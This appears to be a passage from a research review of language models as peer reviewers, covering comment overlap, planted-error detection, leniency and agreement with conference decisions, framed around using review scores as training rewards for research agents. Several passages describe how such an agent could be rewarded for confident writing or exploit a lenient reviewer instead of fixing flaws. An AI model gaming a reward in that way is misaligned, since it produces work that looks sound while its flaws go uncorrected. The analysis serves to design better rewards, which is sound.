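An average overlap can hide large differences in what reviewers comment on. In Liang and colleagues' data, comments on the implications of the research were about seven times as common in GPT-4's reviews as in human reviews, but comments on novelty were less than a tenth as common. Requests for experiments on more datasets were twice as common in GPT-4's reviews. Requests for ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, were nearly seven times as common in human reviews.

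Newer models also emphasize different topics than human reviewers do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers and sorted the criticisms by topic. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than human reviewers did, with a difference of 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4. Several models devoted a larger share to reproducibility, meaning whether the paper has enough detail for someone to repeat the work. The models resembled humans more closely in what they praised than in what they criticized.

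*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) studied 300 ICLR 2026 submissions and found that complaints about missing comparisons with other methods were more common in reviews by three language models, while complaints about computing costs were more common in human reviews. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) argues that similarity to human reviewers shouldn't be the only test of an LLM reviewer, because the two do partly different jobs. That is reasonable for a conference that uses both, but a developer who uses only the LLM reviewer loses whatever humans would have added. If the model's scores follow its criticisms, an agent trained on those scores would also have less reason to write clearly.

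### AI reviews resemble one another

A developer could try to fill the gaps by collecting several AI reviews of each paper, but this helps less if the reviews repeat one another. Baumann and colleagues tested for repetition in GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers. They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and wording, and measured the similarity between embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

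| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

The AI reviews were more alike in both cases, and their scores agreed with each other more than with human scores. But embeddings pick up style as well as substance, and AI reviews share much of their style. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

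The second row of the table suggests that style strongly affects similarity, because reviews of different papers should have little substance in common. Reviewing the same paper raises the similarity of human reviews by 0.34, from 0.470 to 0.811. It raises the similarity of AI reviews to 0.882, an increase of 0.24 from GPT-5.1's baseline and 0.33 from Claude's. The comparison is rough, since similarity can't exceed 1 and 0.882 covers both models. But it means that AI reviews of the same paper could be more similar than human ones entirely because of habits the models bring to every paper.

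Baumann and colleagues reply that the difference within papers is larger relative to the spread when they compare only the weaknesses and questions. Similar summaries therefore can't explain the difference, but the compared text still includes the stock questions. They acknowledge that using two models with one prompt probably made the reviews more alike. In the real ICLR 2026 reviews, for which reviewers presumably used many models and prompts, similarity across papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest, a much smaller difference.

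Kim and colleagues paired each point in one review with each point in another review of the same paper. When both reviewers were AI, 20.9% of pairs matched, compared with 3.4% when both were human. The AI rate is higher partly because the AI reviews were shorter. If two reviews make the same n points, only n of the n² pairs match, or 1/n. The maximum is therefore about 24% for the AI reviews, which averaged 4.2 points, and 11% for the human reviews, which averaged 8.8. The AI reviewers came close to their maximum, while the humans reached about a third of theirs. So most of what one AI reviewer said probably recurred in another's review, even though the models came from three different companies. But they all had the same instructions, and a limit of five points may have pushed them toward the most obvious problems.

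This repetition limits what extra AI reviews can add. If each of three AI reviewers independently raised 27.1% of a human's points, together they would raise 61%. They actually raised 46.3%, though some of the shortfall may come from human points that are hard for any reviewer to find.

Gusev found a similar pattern in reviews submitted to conferences and journals. In the two most recent ICLR cycles, two reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more when a detector flagged both as AI-written or AI-edited than when it flagged neither. To see how much of this was due to style, Gusev had a language model polish or rewrite pairs of old human reviews without changing their points. This raised measured overlap by only 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, so most of the difference seems to be in substance.

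Overlap among all ICLR reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A paper's third review raised 5.46 problems that the first two had not, down from 6.12 a year earlier, although reviews contained about as many points as before. Overlap also rose between reviews that the detector did not flag, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers used language models in ways it missed.

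Training a model to review papers may make the repetition worse. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.43 for human committees, 0.31 for the best automated system and 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), training on AI-written reviews narrowed a model's range of ratings and made its reviews of the same paper more alike. That experiment tested one family of models and compared reviews using embeddings, so some of the lost variety may be stylistic. But a developer who trains an LLM reviewer on recent ICLR reviews will be using many AI-written examples, even if unintentionally.

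## Are language-model reviews any good, and do they catch errors?

Comment overlap doesn't measure whether a criticism is correct, so researchers either ask specialists to judge the reviews or plant a known error in a paper and check whether the review reports it. Language models do very well when people judge their reviews, but their results are much less consistent when they have to find planted errors.

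### Forty-five scientists judge the criticisms

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 Nature-family papers. A scientist from the paper's subfield decided whether each criticism was correct. The scientist then rated the significance of the correct criticisms and, for those at least marginally significant, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, highly significant and well supported.

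| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect nearly twice as often as the best human reviewer's (13.8% against 7.7%), but its correct criticisms were more often important. Its lead in fully positive criticisms was statistically significant, while Claude's and Gemini's leads were not. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerating minor problems.

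These percentages favor a reviewer who makes a few well-chosen points, and the AI reviewers could make at most five per paper. GPT-5.2 chose its points better, but the top-rated humans made more good ones. The humans made 544 fully positive criticisms, about 5.0 per review, and GPT-5.2 made 259, about 2.4 per review. (Both totals count some papers twice, because two scientists rated them.) Without the limit, GPT-5.2 might have made more good points, or only more weak ones. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases.

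The ratings are also noisy. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time. But most criticisms were rated correct, so two raters would agree about 80% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less affected by such lopsided ratings, which gives 0.82. On significance, where GPT-5.2 had its advantage, the scientists agreed only 59.9% of the time.

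### Claude against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most favorable result for AI reviewers. It used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they had received as high or very high quality.

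Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews. GPT-5.5 saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in each area, such as methods or communication.

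GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking without seeing the papers, so it could judge how convincing a criticism was but not whether it was true. When it was given the papers in a later check, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

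That seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewers. But the studies used different models and counted different things. A review can describe a paper accurately and still criticize it wrongly, for example by faulting a study for lacking a control group when its design doesn't need one. Checking the review's claims against the manuscript may not expose that mistake, but a specialist in the subfield might notice it.

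Three former journal editors also compared 10 of the pairs without knowing that one review in each came from an AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments (Turner 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). The result is therefore unlikely to reflect only a language model's bias toward another model's writing, but 10 pairs is a small sample. Erz (2026) relays other objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*: a language model produced the areas of comparison, nearly all the papers were quantitative, and the editors may have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects.

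rapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive and constructive, and not to dwell on whether a paper meets a particular standard, so King and Worthington compared how well people and Claude help authors revise. But they didn't measure whether the revised papers were better.

### Smaller comparisons disagree

In *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts after investigators had put the reviews into the same format. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. A pilot at the *BMJ*, described in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions* (Alahdab, Franco and colleagues), also favored AI, but it covered only five submissions and one editor rated all the reviews.

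Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington, the human reviews made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment.

In *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026), authors who compared human and AI reviews of their own papers also preferred the human ones. The 109 who rated the reviews scored human reviewers higher than the AI for insight, detail and evidence, and about the same for clarity and politeness. They knew which review was which, and they compared one AI review with the combined comments of typically three people. But two of the three researchers had founded the company that made the AI tool, so any bias the researchers had probably favored the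 tool.

### Padding a review raises its rating

All these comparisons assume that people can recognize a good review. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, using 10 reviews from NeurIPS 2022. They made a longer version of each review without adding useful content, by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract, and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions as sentences. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755.

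They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs to rate either a short version of a review or a longer, padded one. The long versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. On five-point scales, padding raised ratings for coverage by 0.83 points, constructiveness by 0.37, supporting evidence by 0.31, and understanding of the paper by 0.25. The evaluators had access to the papers, and most had written reviews like these before.

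Length can't explain all of the AI reviewers' success. Turner notes that Claude kept its advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and also when they rewrote the human reviews in an AI style. Length and format are harder to rule out in Kim and colleagues' study, where each AI criticism came with quotations from the paper, its code or other sources, and a comment on each quotation, while a human criticism might be two sentences long. The scientists may have been right to give more credit for the extra evidence, but if a repeated summary can raise a rating for evidence, quotations probably can too.

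Authors' ratings are also biased toward favorable reviews. After adjusting for length and for other people's ratings of the same reviews, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection 1.4 points lower than those recommending acceptance. A developer who used authors' satisfaction to choose an LLM reviewer would therefore tend to choose a lenient one.

The judged quality of a review has some connection with finding errors. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which medical editors rated reviews of a fictitious paper with known flaws, and the ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws the reviewers reported.

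### Planted errors

Planting an error in a paper gives researchers something definite to look for in its reviews. For one kind of error, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) takes a paper whose model was trained and tested on separate data and edits it to say that the same data was used for both. Another passage still describes the separate data, so an attentive reader can notice the contradiction.

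Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, automated this for 257 papers from AI conferences.

1. A language model turns the paper into a graph, in which the nodes are claims, pieces of evidence, methods and so on, and the links show how they are related.
2. The distance of each node from the nearest main claim is the number of links between them. An error at a short distance counts as more severe.
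3. The system picks one node at each distance and rewrites its text to contradict the rest of the paper. Each contradiction goes into a separate copy, which gives 1,164 copies in all.
4. An LLM reviewer reviews the copy, and another model, OpenAI's o3, decides whether the review identified the contradiction.

The review systems detected more of the contradictions close to a main claim, which is encouraging because those errors matter most. These errors may be easier to catch because papers usually repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an altered claim conflicts with more of the text.

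When a review had caught the contradiction, o3 recognized this 86.8% of the time, so a measured detection rate of 50% would really be about 58%. But human raters found that 34% of a sample of contradictions didn't fit the neighboring sentences. These may be easier to spot than real errors, which would inflate the detection rate.

Detection rates vary widely across other tests. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested frontier models and two commercial review tools on 10 psychology papers with 100 planted errors in total. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used papers in astrophysics and machine learning. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 altered papers from *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026), each with one error in a finding, result or conclusion. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) used papers in which a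 figure contradicts another part of the paper.

| Test | Errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 in psychology papers | 30% to 71%, depending on the system |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 177 in astrophysics papers | About 71% for the specialized system Skepthical, about 62% for the best single model, 40.7% for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
| *ProReviewer* | 115, one per paper | 27% for the best system, 15% to 21% for three others that used a much larger model |
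| *When Figures Disagree with Text* | Contradictions involving a figure | 15.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.83% for five other models combined |

The best of these rates are more than twice the rate at which the *BMJ*'s human reviewers caught major errors, although the papers and errors were different. The rates range from below 1% to 71%, depending on the model, the instructions, and the kind of error, so no single figure is useful for LLM reviewers as a group.

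Training a model specifically to write reviews may make it worse at catching errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested two open models tuned to review machine-learning papers, and they caught 1.7% and 2.8% of the errors planted in papers from that field. They may have learned to imitate human reviewers, who seldom list contradictions. They may also have been weaker models to begin with. In contrast, Bianchi and colleagues' checker, which looked only for objective mistakes, found 60% of those planted.

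Using several different models catches more errors than using one. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 errors, while all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. These results look more promising than those of Kim and colleagues, where the five-point AI reviews heavily repeated one another. But combining systems also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

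False alarms can be very common. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three open models the full text of thousands of published articles and asked whether each contained clear errors. All three flagged most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them. A check of 30 articles found two plausible cases, both too complex to be sure about. An LLM reviewer that recommends rejecting most papers may be no better at finding errors than a lenient one.

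### Why a good review can miss the decisive flaw

Kim and colleagues mostly measured precision, the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are good. Planted-error tests measure recall, the share of a paper's flaws that the reviewer finds, and a reviewer can have high precision without high recall.

Suppose a paper claims that a new method doubles accuracy, but the result is false because some of the test data was also in the training data. A reviewer asks for a stronger comparison, a useful extra experiment and a clearer figure, and points out an undefined symbol, but misses the overlap. Every criticism is correct, and the author will probably be grateful. The review has 100% precision but zero recall for the flaw that makes the result false. A review that says only "your test data is in your training data" might get a low rating for coverage and constructiveness, but a reward for correct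 research should favor it over the first review.

Language-model reviewers can also discuss the part of a paper that contains an error without identifying the error. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, the five weaker models mentioned the flawed element in 55.4% of their reviews but identified the contradiction in under 1%. A specialist skimming such a review might conclude that the model had examined the right figure.

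### When noticing an error doesn't lower the score

Even when a model reports an error, it may not change the paper's score much. *PaperAnchor* (2026) edited 60 recent papers and had three of Anthropic's models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, score each version from 0 to 100. In one version, five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores barely fell.

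*PaperAnchor* takes this to mean that the models find the errors but don't penalize them. That may overstate how many errors the models notice, because the count includes wrong numbers that a review only repeated in its summary. A reviewer can copy a number without noticing that a table contradicts it.

Another version of the papers, with no experiments section and no tables, avoids this ambiguity. Opus lowered its score by about 6 points out of 100, Sonnet by about 2.5, and Haiku not at all. A human reviewer would presumably reject an experimental paper with no experiments in it.

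The models may have trouble judging which problems matter. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the latest models draw most of their criticism from the appendix and treat the paper as one unit, while human reviewers weight the main text and appendix differently. The human and AI reviews it compared covered different papers from different years. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study also complained that AI reviewers exaggerate minor issues. If a missing detail in an appendix lowers the reward as much as a contradiction in the main result, an agent has little reason to fix the contradiction first.

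### What a reward needs

An agent that revises its paper after reading a review can benefit from almost any correct and important criticism, and the evidence for using LLM reviewers this way is fairly strong. An agent trained on the score alone never uses the insight or helpful suggestions in the text. What matters then is how much less a flawed paper earns than a sound one. As a simplification, suppose that the reviewer deducts d points whenever it believes a paper has a serious flaw. Then

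average penalty for a real flaw = (h − f) × d

where h is the chance that it detects a flaw that is there, and f is the chance that it reports one that isn't.

| Reviewer | h | f | d, out of 100 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws and penalizes them | 0.60 | 0.10 | 10 | 5 points |
| Calls most papers flawed | 0.60 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.5 points |
| Finds flaws but barely lowers the score | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 points |

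These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a high detection rate isn't enough. The last two reviewers catch as many flaws as the first but provide a tenth of the incentive to avoid them. Training could still pick up a half-point difference over many papers, but the agent could probably gain more by changing something else, such as how confidently it writes.

A developer can measure the penalty for a serious flaw by planting one in each paper and scoring the papers with and without it. Whoever plants the flaws should check that they are serious. *Tampered ML* (2026) does this by showing human reviewers an experiment's original and altered designs side by side, asking which is sounder, and only then revealing the flaw for them to judge.

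Such a test still covers only flaws that a reader could find in the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an audit of AI research systems for methodological failures that their papers didn't reveal. Auditors with only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would give about 50%. With records of how the research was done, they were right 81.5% of the time. Rerunning calculations can also help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. For the failures that matter most when reviews are used as a reward, giving the reviewer the code and logs may therefore help more than improving its prompt.

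## Do language-model scores match human accept and reject decisions?

Researchers usually test an LLM reviewer by comparing its scores with a conference's decisions on the same papers. The best-known LLM reviewer tested this way is the Automated Reviewer, part of the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities that carries out machine-learning projects from idea to manuscript. The developers built the reviewer to grade the AI Scientist's papers without taking up human reviewers' time.

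### How the Automated Reviewer decides

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., *Nature*, March 2026) describes an Automated Reviewer that runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and imitates a small conference committee.

1. The model receives the paper as a PDF, along with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and an instruction to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue.
2. It fills in a form modeled on the NeurIPS one, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns. It scores soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10 and a confidence level, and makes a preliminary decision to accept or reject.
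3. The system repeats this until it has five independent reviews.
4. The model then takes the role of area chair, reads the five reviews, and writes a meta-review with the final decision.

All five reviews come from o4-mini, so combining them reduces randomness but leaves the model's biases in place.

### The same accuracy with opposite errors

Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's own. One set of 1,000 papers came from 2017 to 2024, so o4-mini could have seen the decisions in its training data. Another set came from 2025, after the training cutoff. The human baseline is the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which a second committee judged the same papers. (The figures match a count that leaves out the withdrawn papers.)

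| | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| False negative rate | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Plain accuracy | 65% | 63% | 73% |
| F1 score | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Sakana AI announced that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". It does on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers, but the two accuracies are nearly swapped. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer got 83% of the accepted papers and 48% of the rejected ones right, while the human committee got 48% and 83% right, respectively.

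The Automated Reviewer is lenient. Its error rates imply that it accepted about 58% of the older papers and 66% of the newer ones, while ICLR accepted 35% and 44%, respectively.

The language-model judge's higher F1 score is weak evidence that it does better than people. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that the judge also accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and it rises when a sample contains more accepted papers. A judge that accepted everything would score 0.52 on the older papers and 0.61 on the newer ones, both above the human score of 0.49.

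Leniency does more harm when most papers are weak, as an agent's papers probably are early in training. For example, an agent might write 1,000 papers of which 100 deserve acceptance.

| | Automated Reviewer (2017–2024 rates) | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving papers accepted | 83 | 48 |
| Undeserving papers accepted | 405 | 153 |
| Share of acceptances that are deserved | 17% | 24% |

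With the 2025 rates, the Automated Reviewer's share falls to 15%. Picking papers at random would give 10%.

The comparison with humans is rough, because the two columns are based on different papers submitted to different conferences. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that no main machine-learning conference has both a full public record of its decisions and a recent two-committee experiment.

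### When leniency matters

A developer who used the Automated Reviewer to pick out good papers would end up with mostly bad ones. This is less of a problem in training. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the agent learns from the difference between the acceptance rates of deserving and undeserving papers. For the Automated Reviewer, that difference is 0.83 − 0.45 = 0.38 on the older papers and 0.31 on the newer ones, compared with 0.48 − 0.17 = 0.31 for the human committee. Group relative policy optimization mostly cancels out leniency that applies equally to every paper.

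Language models can be especially lenient toward weak papers, and this leniency does not cancel out when papers are compared. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open-weight models score papers from OpenReview, the site where ICLR publishes its reviews. On papers that human reviewers rated 7 to 10, the models' scores were off by 0.55 to 1.02 points on average. On papers rated 0 to 3, they were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points, and were nearly always too high. This removed most of the gap between terrible papers and good ones. A model that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern, so the errors may reflect an inability to tell papers apart more than a bias against low scores.

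When Akella and colleagues explained how to use the scale and let the models reason for longer, the average error of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points, with the largest improvement on the weakest papers. However, they found no better alignment with human judgments.

Huang and Zhou (2026) separated leniency from ranking ability more directly in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. They had GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, rate the abstracts of all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions. With an acceptance threshold of 6, the model rejected only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. They then raised the threshold until the model rejected the same share of papers as the humans. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.004 to 0.112, so leniency had hidden a little ability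 to rank papers. Kappa between one human reviewer and the average of the others was 0.341.

Lu and colleagues' table doesn't show whether a stricter threshold would improve the Automated Reviewer. Readers could normally judge this from the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. But the reported AUCs are almost identical to the balanced accuracies, as they would be if they had been calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores.

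### Later systems

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ICLR 2026 papers, split equally among orals, posters and rejected papers. All three models tended to score accepted papers higher than rejected ones. The reported test statistics fit a comparison of 100 accepted papers with 50 rejected ones, although the paper states 200 and 100. Assuming the smaller numbers, the AUCs are 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the average human score.

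None of the three models could distinguish papers accepted as orals from those accepted as posters. Gemini was also more lenient with rejected papers, giving them a median score of 6, above the acceptance threshold. The other two models gave them a median of 4, the same as human reviewers.

Baumann and colleagues found much weaker agreement. On 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated with individual human scores at only 0.15. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's averaged 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the humans, even though the prompt called for very high standards.

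The Stanford Agentic Reviewer seems to match human scores far better. *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* describes how the system searches for related work and scores each paper on seven dimensions. Jiang and Ng used 150 ICLR 2025 submissions to weight the dimensions, then tested the combined score on 147 others. The correlation between the system's score and one human's was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two humans' scores.

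*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) reports the highest figures. Georgantas developed the tool being tested, a commercial-style reviewer called AIPR, and fixed the hypotheses in advance. Running on GPT-5.4-mini, AIPR scored 300 ICLR 2026 papers, and its scores predicted ICLR's accept and reject decisions with an AUC of 0.82. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth.

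| System | Papers | Correlation with human scores | AUC for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Baumann and colleagues) | 60, random | 0.15, with one reviewer | Not reported |
| AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026 (Baumann and colleagues) | 8,015 | Not reported | 0.710 (human reviews: 0.822) |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer (Jiang and Ng) | 147, random | 0.42, with one reviewer | 0.75 (one human: 0.84) |
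| AIPR on GPT-5.4-mini (Georgantas) | 300, half rejected | 0.52, with the average | 0.82 |
| AIPR on GPT-5.4 (Georgantas) | 100, half rejected | 0.60, with the average | 0.87 |

### Why the figures differ so widely

Much of the spread comes from what each study compared the model with. A single review is noisier than an average of several, so the same model correlates less with it. If single human reviews correlate at r, then moving from one review to the average of k multiplies the model's correlation by

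√(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With r = 0.41 and four reviews, the factor is 1.34, which raises the Stanford system's 0.42 to 0.56, in the middle of Georgantas's results.

Two human reviewers' scores also correlated weakly (0.14) on Baumann and colleagues' 60 papers, perhaps because the scores were given before the authors replied. An LLM reviewer therefore agreed with a human about as well as another human did, both here (0.15 against 0.14) and in Jiang and Ng's test (0.42 against 0.41). Both samples are too small to show that the models and humans are really equal, since a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08 with 147 papers.

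Agreement also depends on which papers are chosen, because very good papers are easier to tell from very bad ones than from average ones. Scores from Huang and Zhou's model had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.204 on all ICLR 2025 submissions and 0.422 on 232 papers chosen to cover the full range of scores. In Georgantas's sample, a third of the accepted papers were orals, compared with about 4% at ICLR 2026.

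*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared papers by the number of problems a review system reported in each, treating the paper with more problems as the worse one. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, picked the worse paper 94% of the time when one paper was among those with the highest human scores and the other among those with the lowest. Its accuracy fell to 66% when the pair was an oral, spotlight or award paper and a random rejected one.

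Agreement with human scores varies widely between models. On 50 ICLR papers, Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, while those of one open model had a correlation of −0.01. Prompts seem to matter less. When Georgantas gave GPT-5.4 a single paragraph asking for a score out of 100, its AUC was 0.80. The full AIPR system, with thousands of words of instructions, reached 0.87 on the same papers, but that difference could be chance. The long instructions did make the score steadier, with a variation of 0.7 points between runs compared with 2.8 for the short prompt.

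Jiang and Ng point out that human scores have an unfair advantage in predicting decisions because the area chairs saw them. Baumann and colleagues compared reviews that people had submitted to ICLR, which a detector had labeled as AI-written or not. Most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, so the human average was less noisy, which also favored human scores in the comparison of 0.822 with 0.710. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the figures were closer, at 0.798 and 0.751.

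### What the models agree on

The models' agreement with each other is more worrying for training. Scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49 on Baumann and colleagues' 60 papers, over three times the figure for human reviewers. Some of that agreement could arise because the models judge quality more consistently than people do. If so, they should also agree well with the judgments that human reviewers share.

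A standard correction for noise gives an estimate of that. It divides the correlation between models and humans by the square root of the other two correlations multiplied together:

0.147 / √(0.137 × 0.492) = 0.57

The opinion that the two models share correlates at about 0.57 with the opinion that human reviewers share, though this estimate is very uncertain with only 60 papers. Squaring the correlation suggests that about a third of the variation in the models' shared opinion overlaps with the humans'. The other two thirds might reflect quality that humans miss, or a preference both models have for a certain kind of paper. In either case, an agent trained on the average of both models would learn to satisfy that part of their opinion.

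### Scores and later impact

Akella and colleagues compared scores with citations over five years and found a correlation of 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.14 for human reviewers. For identifying papers in the top 1% of their field by citations, the model's AUC was 0.600 and the humans' was 0.573.

This is weaker support for LLM reviewers than it seems. The dataset included highly cited papers whether reviewers had scored them high or low, but included less cited papers only if reviewers had overrated them. Leaving out the less cited papers that reviewers had correctly scored low puts the humans at a disadvantage. The models may also have read about the papers' success during training, since a paper with five years of citations is old enough to be discussed in a recent model's training data, while the original reviewers had only the manuscript.

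Huang and Zhou's results suggest the opposite. For papers submitted to ICLR 2025, human scores tracked citations better than nearly every method of scoring with GPT-4o-mini. The exception was having the model score papers in groups of five, which gave some information about citations that the human scores lacked. OpenAI released the model before the papers were submitted, so its training data couldn't have included their outcomes. The papers have had little time to collect citations, and a newer model might do better.

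Training a model directly on citations produces much higher correlations. *ReviewGuard* reports a correlation of 0.776 with later citations among rejected papers that other venues published, against 0.492 for human reviewers. The human figure is more than twice what Cortes and Lawrence found among rejected NeurIPS papers, so citations may be unusually easy to predict in this sample. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) cites a comparison by Thelwall in which ChatGPT's scores agreed with citations much more closely in some fields than in others.

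Akella and colleagues also measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing what came before it. Human scores correlated with disruption at −0.09 and gpt-oss-120b's at −0.21. An agent trained on that model's scores would have a somewhat stronger incentive to make small extensions of existing work than one trained on human scores.

### The ceiling set by noisy decisions

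No judge can match human decisions perfectly, because another committee would have made different ones. Huang and Zhou estimate that the average score of an ICLR 2025 paper has a reliability of 0.66. A model that perfectly predicted the average score each paper would get from a very large pool of reviewers would therefore correlate with the actual averages at only √0.66, or about 0.81. In their sample of 232 papers spread across the score scale, the maximum correlation was 0.95.

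Disagreement between committees also limits how well any judge can match accept and reject decisions. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts its top quarter, a judge that scored papers exactly by the committees' shared opinion would have an AUC of about 0.87 against one committee's decisions. With the best threshold, its balanced accuracy would be about 79%. The Automated Reviewer's 66% to 69% is therefore a little over halfway from guessing (50%) to this maximum.

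AIPR's AUC of 0.87 doesn't show that GPT-5.4 has reached this limit, because the limit is higher in a sample with so many orals and the AUC's 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.93. On ordinary submissions, a model could do much better than 0.87 only by predicting the chance element in one committee's decisions, or by having already seen the decisions.

As with comment overlap, a judge would lose points for correctly disagreeing with human decisions, for example by rejecting a paper because of a false proof that the reviewers had missed.

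## What happened when conferences let language models into reviewing?

Many human reviewers at large machine-learning conferences now use language models, with or without permission, and some conferences have built models into the review process. Randomized experiments run by ICLR and ICML give the best evidence of how this affects reviews and scores.

### How many reviews involve a language model

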